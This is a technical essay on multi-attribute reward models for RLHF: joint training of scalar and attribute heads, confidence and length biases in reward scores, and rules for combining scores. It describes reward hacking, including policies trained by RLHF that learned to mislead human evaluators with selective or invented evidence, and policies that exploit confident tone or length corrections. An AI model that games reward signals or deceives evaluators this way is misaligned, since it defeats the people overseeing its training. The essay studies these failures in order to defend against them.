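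These win rates can't show whether splitting the score reduces reward hacking, because they come from selection among 16 answers, which is mild optimisation. A single helpfulness score might do nearly as well as 14 scores at n = 16 but much worse at n = 10,000, if policies can exploit it more easily. An experiment could isolate the effect of splitting by comparing one prompted score with 14 from the same rater and continuing to optimise until one of the two approaches fails.

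The fitted weights also show that sensible qualities can combine into a strange reward. With GPT-3.5 as the rater, the largest weights on HH-RLHF were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for detail and 0.187 for factual accuracy. With Flan-T5-XL, helpfulness got only 0.037, while attention to context got 0.420 and readability got −0.120. A policy trained on these weights would earn more reward by becoming less readable, as long as its other scores stayed the same. Most of the scores are positively correlated, so regression can assign weights that predict people's choices well together but make little sense individually.

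Both versions also gave length a positive weight (0.101 and 0.075). The researchers included length because it helped predict preferences on the Reddit data. If people prefer long answers, a combining formula fitted to their choices will tend to score long answers higher, and splitting the score only makes that preference easier to see.

### Training scalar and attribute heads together

Zhang and colleagues instead built SMORM, a model with a scalar head and several attribute heads on one shared network. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over pairs of answers, and the squared-error loss, averaged over rated answers. The two losses count equally by default. The two datasets don't have to contain the same questions or answers. After training, a developer can take the reward from the scalar head alone, from the mean of the attribute heads, or from the average of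 the two.

The main experiment used gemma-2B-it, an open model with 2 billion parameters, as both the policy and the base for every reward model. The scalar head learned from Skywork80K, a collection of preference pairs. The attribute heads learned from HelpSteer2, in which human annotators rated about 20,000 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers kept only the rated answers that also appeared in Skywork80K, so the joint model trained on no extra answers, but it did have extra labels for some of the Skywork80K answers.

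They then optimised policies on questions from a third collection, Unified-Feedback. The reward models had not been trained on it, so this tested them out of distribution, on material unlike their training data. The reference was a scalar model with 7 billion parameters, trained on all of Unified-Feedback. Best-of-n used 1,000 held-out questions and values of n up to 405, a KL of 5. PPO made one pass through 20,000 questions with no KL penalty.

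Before trying the joint model, the researchers tested the simplest way to add attributes, which was to train a scalar model and an attribute model separately and average their outputs. Under both PPO and best-of-n, the reference score rose steadily along with the proxy score, with no sign of overoptimization. But under best-of-n, the reference score rose less than it did with the scalar model alone, so adding attribute scores to the reward made the selected answers worse in this range.

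Zhang and colleagues blame the attribute model's weakness, and their accuracy tests support this explanation. The RewardBench benchmark consists of pairs of answers, one of which is known to be better. A reward model's accuracy is how often it scores the better answer higher, and guessing would get about 50%.

| Base model and training data | Scalar model alone | Attribute model alone | Joint model, scalar head | Joint model, attribute heads |
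|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback ratings | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 ratings | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback ratings | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 ratings | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |

With the smaller base model, an attribute model trained alone did little better than guessing, even with UltraFeedback's 240,000 GPT-generated ratings. With Mistral 7B, it was about as accurate as the scalar model. A developer who tested split scores only on a small model might therefore reject them for a reason that doesn't apply to larger models.

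In the out-of-distribution test, optimising against the joint model produced higher reference scores than optimising against any alternative, under both PPO and best-of-n. The alternatives included ODIN, which has separate heads for quality and length, and GRM, which trains the reward model to keep generating text as well as scoring it. GRM's reference score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n, so a method that looks safe under one kind of optimisation can fail under the other.

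The scalar head of the joint model did about as well alone as the scalar and attribute heads together. A developer could therefore train a policy on the scalar head alone, without combining attribute scores, and still benefit from the attribute ratings, because they had already changed the features the heads share.

Comparing one head with the average of all of them is less informative than it looks, though. All the heads are linear, so their average is itself a single linear head on the same features. If the scalar score varied much more than the mean rating, it would also dominate the average, and the two rewards would pick nearly the same answers.

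The pattern was similar when the reward models had trained on 20,000 examples from Unified-Feedback itself. Under PPO, the ordinary scalar model's reference score rose slowly and then fell while its proxy score kept rising, whereas the joint model's reference score rose throughout. Under best-of-n with Gemma, the scalar model's reference score fell as KL divergence increased.

With the stronger base model, Mistral 7B, the ordinary scalar model showed no clear reward hacking in the out-of-distribution test, but the joint model still reached higher reference scores. The joint model's advantage in this test came from selecting better answers, since there was no collapse to prevent.

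GPT-4o, used as an independent judge, gave similar results. It compared answers to 500 questions from policies trained with PPO. It preferred the joint model's policy to the ordinary scalar model's in 75.7% of cases when the reward models were trained on the smaller datasets, and in 71.3% when they were trained on the larger ones. With 500 questions, the sampling error is about 2 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs.

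Zhang and colleagues also scored the policies' answers with the joint model's attribute heads to see which qualities had changed. The policy trained on the ordinary scalar model gained in complexity and verbosity but fell in helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The policy trained on the joint model's scalar head gained in all five. This fits the idea that the joint model learned from the ratings to distinguish good answers from long ones. But the attribute heads share their features with the head that trained the second policy, so answers that exploited flaws in those features could have raised all five scores. The rise in the reference score is stronger evidence because it is independent of those features.

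### How far these results isolate splitting

The joint model and the ordinary scalar model had the same base and were compared at equal KL in the best-of-n test, but the experiment was less well controlled in other respects. PPO had no KL penalty, so policies with equal amounts of training may have ended up at different distances from the starting model. The reference model was not one of the models being compared, but it was a scalar model trained on preferences, and in the in-distribution test its training data came from the same collection as the proxies' data. All the scores in the graphs start from zero, which removes differences in starting level but not in scale, so the gap between proxy and reference scores is hard to compare across reward models. The best-of-n runs also stopped at a KL of 5, half the KL reached in the longest runs by Gao and colleagues.

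The biggest difference between the models is their training data. In the in-distribution test, the ordinary scalar model was trained on 20,000 examples, and the joint model was trained on those plus HelpSteer2. Even in the out-of-distribution test, where the researchers filtered the rated answers, the joint model had human ratings that the scalar model lacked. An ordinary scalar model might have improved as much with extra preference pairs derived from the same ratings.

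A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to controlling for this. They converted the UltraFeedback ratings into preference pairs by comparing each answer's combined rating, then trained three reward models from Llama-3.2-3B. The scalar model trained on the pairs scored 52.9 on RewardBench, and the attribute model trained on the original ratings scored 50.0. The scalar head of the joint model, which was trained on both, scored 56.4. All the labels came from the same ratings, so a second source of data can't explain the gain. But converting ratings to pairs discards some information, all three models scored close to chance, and the experiment measured only accuracy.

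The joint training method was not very sensitive to the weight of the attribute loss. At a weight of 0.1 or 1, the scalar and attribute heads were both more accurate than their separately trained equivalents. At 10, the scalar head was slightly less accurate than its equivalent, and at 0.01, the attribute heads were slightly less accurate than theirs.

The 2025 paper lacks a more basic comparison because it describes policies optimised against the joint model's scalar head and against the average of all its heads, but none optimised against the attribute heads alone. It therefore provides good evidence for learning from attribute ratings but little for using attribute scores as the reward. The abstract of the version that Zhang and colleagues published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 makes the same distinction. It credits the rating task with making the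 single-objective reward harder to hack, and the preference task with making the attribute scores more accurate.

### What the joint model's theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the scalar head does so well alone. It concerns the mean attribute score, s̄(x, y), and gives a lower limit for it:

s̄(x, y) ≥ c · r(x, y) − ε

Here r is the score from the scalar head, and c and ε are nonnegative constants. Since c · r grows with r, an answer with a high scalar score can't have a very low mean attribute score.

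The proof relies on both scores being linear in the same features. Averaging the attribute heads gives one list of coefficients, which can always be written as c times the scalar head's coefficients plus a remainder. The theorem assumes that the features have a maximum size, so the remainder can change any answer's score by at most ε. It also assumes that answers people prefer tend to have higher overall ratings, which keeps c from being negative.

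The limit can be too loose to be useful. Suppose c is 0.5 and ε is 2. An answer with a scalar score of 3 must then have a mean attribute score of at least −0.5, and an answer with a scalar score of 1 must have at least −1.5. The theorem allows the first answer to get −0.5 and the second to get 2. Raising the scalar score therefore raises the guaranteed minimum, but the mean attribute score may still fall. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for ε but don't measure it, so the strength of the guarantee in their experiments is unknown.

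Both sides of the inequality are also predictions. In the ibuprofen example, a confident tone might raise both the scalar score and the correctness score of the long, wrong answer. The inequality would hold, and the patient would still get dangerous advice. The assumption of positive correlation can't prevent this, because people who are fooled by a confident tone may both prefer the answer and rate it highly.

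The proof also doesn't depend on joint training. It would apply to two heads fitted afterwards to any fixed set of features that met the same assumptions, so it can't explain why features shaped by both losses resist reward hacking better than features shaped by one.

A second theorem addresses that question more directly, using Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a set of data determines a model's parameters. The information from ratings and preferences adds up, so training on both should give more precise estimates than training on either alone. Zhang and colleagues use this to derive a lower expected squared error for both kinds of head.

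The argument assumes that each label is the true score plus random noise, and that with enough data the model's estimates are right on average. Under those assumptions, more labels of almost any relevant kind would help, including preference pairs. But if annotators favour long answers in both their picks and their ratings, adding ratings reduces the uncertainty in the model's estimates without correcting their bias towards length.

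### Why benchmark accuracy doesn't settle the question

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may not show how well it resists reward hacking, because accuracy is an average over a fixed set of answer pairs, while optimisation searches for the answers that the reward model overrates most. Comparing reward models by accuracy would, however, take much less compute than optimising policies against them.

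Suppose a reward model ranks all answers correctly except for 1 in 100, which it rates far too highly. About 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the model is at least 98% accurate. A best-of-16 sample has a 15% chance of including an overrated answer, which the reward model will then select. With best-of-256, the chance is 92%. A second reward model might be only 75% accurate because it confuses answers of nearly equal quality, but it would do almost no harm if it never picks a bad answer over a good one.

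Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of each mistake. Two reward models may rank every pair identically even if one overrates an answer by 1 point and the other overrates it by 20. Best-of-n would pick the same answer with either model, but PPO would reinforce the overrated answer much more strongly with the 20-point error.

A lemma by Zhang and colleagues shows that small errors in the scores lead to small errors in the predicted preferences, because the slope of σ is never more than 1/4. If the difference between two scores is off by 0.4, for example, the predicted chance of preferring one answer is off by at most 0.1. The lemma has a similar limit, because its bound averages over answers like those in the dataset. Optimisation moves the policy away from those answers, towards ones where the average error can be much larger.

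Experiments support this reasoning. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with almost equal accuracy often ranked different candidates first out of 16. Zhang and colleagues tested nine public reward models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which is designed to reveal a bias towards style. In RM-Bench's "Hard" pairs, the better answer is concise and the worse one is detailed. The model with the highest RewardBench score, 93.1, rated the better answer higher in only 46.6% of the Hard pairs, which is worse than chance. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two results was only about 0.23.

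The best result on the Hard pairs, 56.1%, came from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a multi-attribute model trained on HelpSteer2. That could be because rating qualities separately helps a model distinguish a good answer from a long one, or because the model has 340 billion parameters, 17 times as many as the largest scalar model in the test. ArmoRM, a multi-attribute model with 8 billion parameters, scored 50.1%, within the 46.6% to 53.0% range of the 8-billion-parameter models that the paper classes as single-objective. The models also differ in their training data, so the results can't show whether splitting the score reduces length bias.

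An overall accuracy figure can also hide faults in individual attributes. Zhang and colleagues trained an attribute model on HelpSteer2 alone and compared its scores for the better and worse answers in each RM-Bench pair. In the Easy pairs, where the better answer is the more detailed one, the complexity score was 0.90 higher for the better answer, in normalised units. In the Hard pairs, it was 0.56 higher for the worse answer. The correctness score was not a reliable check on this, because in the Easy pairs it was on average 0.32 lower for the better answer.

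## Checking what can fool each attribute score

People's ratings of correctness can also depend on other features of a response, and a head trained on those ratings learns to reward those features too. Confident wording is among the best-studied examples. The same is true of any attribute, so a developer needs to test each score separately.

### From the rater to the policy

Errors in an attribute score can start with the people who rate the answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. In a hidden instruction, they told the models either to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers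 checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Tone of the answers | Marked as factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The true error rates are uncertain because, judging from the percentages, the researchers checked only 50 to 60 answers in each tone. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The effect of tone on the crowdworkers is clearer. They reported an error rate 5 percentage points below the researchers' for cautious answers and 22 points below for assertive ones, and the difference between those gaps is about twice its standard error.

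Hedging can be useful, so a reward shouldn't simply discourage it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people accepted 59% of an AI system's incorrect turns when it didn't hedge them, but only 34% when it hedged exactly those turns. When the system instead hedged based on its own uncertainty estimates, misplaced hedges lowered people's ratings of correctness.

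Training a head on ratings like these passes the error on. Suppose that each rating t follows

t = q + b·c + noise

where q is the answer's real correctness, c is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one, and b is the bonus that raters give for confidence. The squared-error loss is lowest when the head predicts the average rating for each kind of answer, which is q + b·c. As with a bias towards length, collecting more ratings leaves b unchanged. The head may also rely on tone more than the raters did, because tone is easier to detect in a text than truth.

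Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found this preference in trained reward models. They took answers from RewardBench and added a line stating the writer's confidence, from 0 to 10. When two copies of an answer differed only in that line, the reward models consistently scored the copy with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 higher than the one with 0 to 3, whether people had preferred or rejected the original answer.

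One of the models was ArmoRM, which combines 19 attribute scores, so splitting the score didn't prevent the bias. But the result concerns ArmoRM's overall choice between two answers, so it doesn't show whether the correctness score, another attribute score or the combining formula caused the preference. A number at the end of an answer is also a less natural sign of confidence than the answer's wording.

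Newer scalar models still score hedged wording lower. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. They compared direct answers with the same answers prefixed with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

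The penalty for hedging may matter more than any bonus for emphasis. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes an earlier test in which reward models gave hedged statements negative scores but scored plain statements above emphatic ones.

A policy trained on such scores may become more confident, more persuasive or both. Leng and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions. The models' stated confidence varied widely before training on preferences but was mostly high afterwards.

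In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. With a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments, PPO raised people's approval of the answers by 6.0 percentage points but hardly changed how many were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the earlier answers and 65.1% of the later ones.

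The evaluators' comments suggest that the policy had learned to do more than sound confident. The evaluators described evidence that was selective or invented, and arguments that were consistent but untrue. A correctness head could pass a test of whether a confident tone raises its score and still reward such evidence and arguments.

Training doesn't always increase confidence, though. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model using GRPO and a recent scalar reward model. The trained model's stated confidence stayed at its starting level, and rose only when they added a length penalty.

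### Hedge stripping in RewardHackBench

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents RewardHackBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models detect when a necessary caveat is missing. It contains 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a deliberately faulty one, and covers 13 kinds of fault. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers, and a language model rewrote each answer to introduce a single fault. Law students then reviewed the pairs. The faulty versions averaged 1.01 times the length of the originals, so length is unlikely to explain the results.

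Liu and colleagues tested eight scalar models on 967 of the pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the sound answer higher, overall and on "hedge stripping" pairs, where the faulty answer leaves out appropriate caveats.

| Scalar reward model | Parameters | All faults | Hedge stripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5% | 71.4% |
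| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 billion | 70.0% | 74.3% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.2% | 21.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1% | 62.9% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 billion | 71.8% | 40.0% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20 billion | 79.9% | 77.1% |

A model's overall result is a poor guide to how it handles hedge stripping. The model with the best overall result came fifth on this fault, behind the model with the worst overall result. GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the answer without its caveats higher in almost four out of five pairs, although it ranked every pair correctly for one of the other faults. The percentages imply about 70 hedge-stripping pairs, so the standard error for this model is around 5 percentage points and its result is well below chance.

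These results don't show whether attribute scores would do better, because all eight models are scalar. Stripping hedges can also change an answer's accuracy as well as its tone. For example, an answer that leaves out that a rule applies only in some states sounds more certain but is less accurate. To measure the effect of tone alone, a developer has to vary tone without changing accuracy.

### Crossing truth with tone

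In a simple test, the developer compares the correctness head's scores for four answers to each question: a true one and a false one, each in a hedged and a confident version. The questions need answers that the developer can verify, and the true and false answers should be about equally long and detailed.

Changing only a few words keeps the versions comparable. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), the hedged versions use words such as "might", "possibly" and "seems", and the confident ones use "definitely" and "clear", among others. The researchers assigned tone at random, regardless of whether the text contained an error, and checked that their edits hadn't changed its length. They also included a neutral tone. With a neutral version, a developer can tell whether the head penalises hedging, rewards confident wording or does both.

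For the patient taking lisinopril, the true answer could be "Ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril" and the false one could be "Ibuprofen is harmless with lisinopril". The hedged versions might begin "I'm not certain, but I think". The scores in this table are invented averages over many such questions.

| Content | Hedged | Confident | Gain from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
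| False | 2.4 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Gain from truth | 0.7 | 0.3 | |

Confidence raises the score by an average of (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7 points, and truth raises it by an average of (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5. Confidence adds more to false answers (0.9) than to true ones (0.5). A confident falsehood scores 3.3 and a hedged truth scores 3.1, so a policy that isn't sure of the answer would score higher by stating a falsehood confidently than by giving a hedged true answer.

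Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model that can judge the question should rank a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. By this ranking, confidence should raise the score of a true answer and lower the score of a false one. In the invented example, the gain of 0.5 for true answers is therefore acceptable, but the gain of 0.9 for false ones is a fault.

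Average scores can hide frequent errors on particular questions, so the developer should also measure the percentage of questions on which the confident falsehood scores higher than the hedged truth. With 200 questions, the standard error of that percentage is at most about 3.5 points. Separate percentages for medicine, law and other subjects also help, because a head that can recognise false statements in one subject may depend on tone in another.

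Every head needs the same test, because tone can also affect scores that have nothing to do with truth. Suppose that confidence adds 0.7 to the correctness score, 0.4 to completeness and 0.1 to conciseness, while truth adds 0.5 to correctness and nothing to the others. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the effects on the combined score are

confidence: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.49

truth: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

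Confidence raised the correctness score 1.4 times as much as truth did, and it raised the combined score almost twice as much as truth did. Adding attributes made the bias worse because the extra heads reward tone and ignore truth, so testing only the correctness head would have missed the increase.

The same method can test other ways of fooling a score. For example, restating a point in different words shouldn't raise completeness, and adding an unsupported citation shouldn't raise correctness. A developer can also add a wrong guess to the user's question and check whether the head favours an answer that agrees with the guess. Fein and colleagues ran this test on their five scalar models, using only questions that each model got right without the guess. The models favoured the answer that agreed with the wrong guess in 24% to 63% of cases.

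### Repairing a head that rewards tone

One way to correct a head is to train it on examples like those in the test. Leng and colleagues took pairs in which people preferred answer a to answer b and made two copies of each answer, one stating high confidence and one stating low confidence. They then trained the reward model further with this loss:

loss = −ln σ( r(a, high) − r(a, low) ) − ln σ( r(b, low) − r(b, high) )

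The first term trains the model to reward confidence in the preferred answer, and the second trains it to reward doubt in the rejected one. This assumes that people prefer correct answers. If they preferred a confident falsehood, the loss would train the model to reward that confidence.

A policy trained on the corrected scores stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy. On a set of common-sense questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.22 with the original reward model and 0.12 with the corrected one, while accuracy hardly changed (77.5% and 77.1%). But the policy's confidence still gave little indication of which answers were right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the chance that the right one had the higher confidence, counting ties as half, was 51% with the original reward model and 56% with the corrected one, compared with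 50% for guessing.

Fein and colleagues avoided retraining by editing the reward model's features. They averaged the features of hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed some or all of that direction from the features f of each answer:

f′ = f − α (p · f) p

With α = 1, the edit removes the direction completely. It reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and left their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%.

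A similar edit for stated confidence levels had less consistent results. Fein and colleagues measured the rank correlation between correctness and the confidence level that each reward model favoured. At α = 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. For the second model, the edit probably removed useful information about correctness along with the bias, so a developer has to choose α separately for each model.

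HARVE, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced with RewardHackBench, edits the head instead of the features. For each targeted fault, it finds the pairs in which the model scores the faulty answer higher and averages the difference in features between the faulty and sound answers. If v is the head's list of coefficients, the edited head is

v′ = v − αPv

where Pv is the part of v that lies along the directions for the targeted faults. Across the eight models, this raised the rate of choosing the sound answer by an average of 21.1 percentage points for those faults. The side effects varied. For GRM-Llama-3.2, accuracy on the hard RM-Bench pairs rose from 32% to 64% for chat but fell from 36% to 29% for mathematics.

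HARVE should also work on a linear attribute head, although Liu and colleagues tested it only on scalar models. A developer could edit the correctness head without changing the conciseness head. Making the same edit to every head, however, would be equivalent to editing the combined head once, because v′ is linear in v.

### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when a person's general impression of something affects their ratings of its separate qualities. A doctor who likes an answer's style might also rate it higher for correctness and completeness. The correctness and completeness heads would then learn the same error from their labels, and averaging their scores wouldn't cancel it.

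Hosking and colleagues found evidence of this in their error labels. In some pairs, one answer had been written for a different question. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as less relevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Neither judgement should depend on the question. The instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request and to judge each quality separately where possible, but this wasn't enough to keep the ratings separate.

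Separate ratings can still improve on a single score. When Hosking and colleagues used ten kinds of error to predict overall quality ratings, factual errors lowered the rating much less than refusals did. A separate correctness score lets a developer give factual errors more weight than people gave them in their overall ratings. But if people miss an error because it is worded confidently, giving their correctness ratings more weight won't correct for it.

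It is tempting to measure the halo effect by checking how closely the ratings for different qualities are correlated. Correlation alone can't reveal it, because good qualities may really occur together. Suppose two real qualities each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of c, and that a general impression with variance v, independent of both, is added to each rating. The correlation between the ratings is then

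(c + v)/(1 + v)

If the qualities are unrelated and v is 0.5, the correlation between their ratings is 0.33. It is also 0.33 if there is no halo effect and the qualities themselves have a correlation of 0.33. High correlations between HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness ratings, for example, could come from either cause.

A developer can separate the two causes by changing one quality and checking the scores for the others. Following Hosking and colleagues, they could give each head a sound answer paired with the wrong question. The relevance score should fall, but a score for internal consistency should not. A correctness score should also stay the same if the head is meant to judge whether statements are true in general, but it should fall if the head is meant to judge whether the answer correctly addresses the question.

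Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between overall quality and assertiveness, and of 0.53 between overall quality and language complexity. These correlations don't show causation, because people may also see a good answer as more assertive.

### Taking length out of the score

Length can affect many attribute scores at once. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM and reported that most of its attribute scores were highly correlated with its verbosity score. A combining formula with only positive weights would therefore have favoured long answers. To prevent this, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

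sₖ′ = sₖ − λₖ · s_verbosity

ArmoRM sets each λₖ so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback. The calculation is simpler for ordinary correlation, where λₖ is the covariance of the original and verbosity scores divided by the variance of the verbosity score. If both scores have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, then λₖ is 0.6. An answer with a correctness score of 4.0 and a verbosity score of 3.0 gets a corrected score of 4.0 − 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.2. A less wordy answer with scores of 3.4 and 2.0 gets the same corrected score.

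ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the scalar model that supplied its features. Those features stayed fixed while the new parts were trained, so the gain didn't come from better features. But ArmoRM also used extra data and weights that changed with the question, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the verbosity correction contributed. The comparison also measured accuracy, not resistance to reward hacking.

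The correction removes an average relationship between verbosity and the other scores, including any part that reflects real quality, since a complete answer often has to be longer. If the other scores stay the same, the corrected reward rises whenever the verbosity score falls, so a policy might leave out useful detail or write long answers that the verbosity head gives a low score. The correction doesn't deal with tone either, since ArmoRM already included it when Leng and colleagues found that the model favoured stated confidence.

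Removing the average relationship between length and score can create a new bias. Suppose programming questions tend to get long answers with high scores, while yes-or-no questions tend to get short answers with low scores. Length and score are then correlated across the whole dataset, even if extra length doesn't change the score for any one question. Subtracting a length effect estimated from the whole dataset would penalise the longer answers to each question.

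Lamparth and colleagues found this problem with a different correction, which fits a smooth curve to reward and length and subtracts it. Across all answers to the questions in AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 in five reward models. But best-of-n compares answers to the same question, and among those, the four newer models now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

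Developers can also overcorrect for length bias during training. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained on data chosen to reduce this bias, were less accurate on school mathematics problems when the correct answer was wordy, and sometimes favoured a shorter wrong answer.

ODIN trains its reward model with two heads to remove the effect of length from the reward. The length head learns to follow length, and the quality head learns to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head, so the final reward is an ordinary scalar. This reduces the direct reward for length on answers like those in the training data, but it leaves other biases that the quality head has learned.

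Reducing the reward for length can make another bias worse. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) in their GRPO experiment. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

| Measure after training | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
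| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the policy also became slightly more confident and much less accurate. Hedges take up space, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to favour the more confident text that remains. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The loss of accuracy may have had other causes, such as less room for reasoning. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have judged the penalty a success.

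The experiment used a simple length penalty, not ArmoRM's correction or ODIN. Lamparth and colleagues class all three as corrections for a single bias, which can leave other biases in place or strengthen them. They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out. To do so, they construct four starting policies with the same reward model, correction and results on all such tests. After training, the correction succeeds fully with the first policy, while with the second it succeeds but shifts another bias. With the third, it replaces one bias with another without improving true quality, and with the fourth, it overcorrects.

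The test that crosses truth with tone can likewise reveal a fault in a head, but passing it doesn't show that training on the head will be safe. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the answers that the reward model selects or trains a policy to write, using at least two different starting policies. They suggest measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. They reviewed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported all the evidence needed to show that a correction had succeeded. Even a full set of these measurements can't rule out a shift to a bias that it doesn't cover.

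## Choosing how to combine the attribute scores

After testing the attribute scores individually, a developer still has to choose a rule for combining them. The usual rule, a weighted sum, lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. Other rules limit this. The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how much the choice can matter.

| Answer | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness |
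|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Answer B covers everything the user asked about in few words, but most of it is wrong. The next table gives each answer's reward under five rules for combining the scores, with equal weights. In the last column, B's confident tone has wrongly raised its correctness score to 0.9.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Answer B with a fooled correctness score |
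|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Normalise each score, then sum | −0.71 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Minimum | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sum of logarithms | −1.07 | −1.61 | −0.11 |
| Sum, if correctness is at least 0.5 | 2.1 | Rejected | 2.9 |

The sum and the normalised sum rank B higher. The other three rules rank A higher, because under them B's perfect scores for completeness and conciseness can't make up for its correctness score of 0.2. If B's tone inflates its correctness score, every rule ranks B higher. A's normalised total then falls to −2.12, because that rule scores each answer relative to the others. A stricter rule therefore helps only when the attribute on which an answer is bad gets a low score.

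### Trades that a weighted sum allows

A weighted sum discourages a trick only if the trick's weighted losses on some scores exceed its weighted gains on others. Answer B loses 0.5 on correctness but gains a total of 0.6 on completeness and conciseness, so it wins. The developer could reverse this result by making the correctness weight more than 1.2 times each of the other two.

Changing the weights doesn't always work. Suppose a policy can write precise but partial answers, which score 1.0 for correctness and 0.1 for completeness, or thorough but unreliable ones, which score 0.1 and 1.0. It can also write balanced answers that score 0.5 on both. If the weights add up to 1, a balanced answer always gets 0.5, while the better of the other two gets at least 0.55, so no choice of weights ranks the balanced answer first. Taking the minimum of the two scores does, because the balanced answer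 then gets 0.5 and the others get 0.1.

This is a standard argument for non-linear rules in multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of training with several rewards that may conflict. It depends on applying the rule to each answer before averaging. A policy that writes precise answers half the time and thorough ones the other half averages 0.55 on both scores. Applying the rule to those averages would rank this mixed policy above the balanced one, even though every answer has a serious fault. Taking the minimum for each answer first gives the mixed policy only 0.1.

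### Normalising each score before adding

The normalised sum is

R(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ (sₖ(x, y) − mₖ)/dₖ

Here mₖ and dₖ are the mean and standard deviation of score k among the policy's answers to the same question. Dividing by dₖ discourages the policy from pursuing one score just because it varies more. Within one group of answers, the result is still a weighted sum, with weights wₖ/dₖ, so the policy can still make up for a loss on one score with a gain on another.

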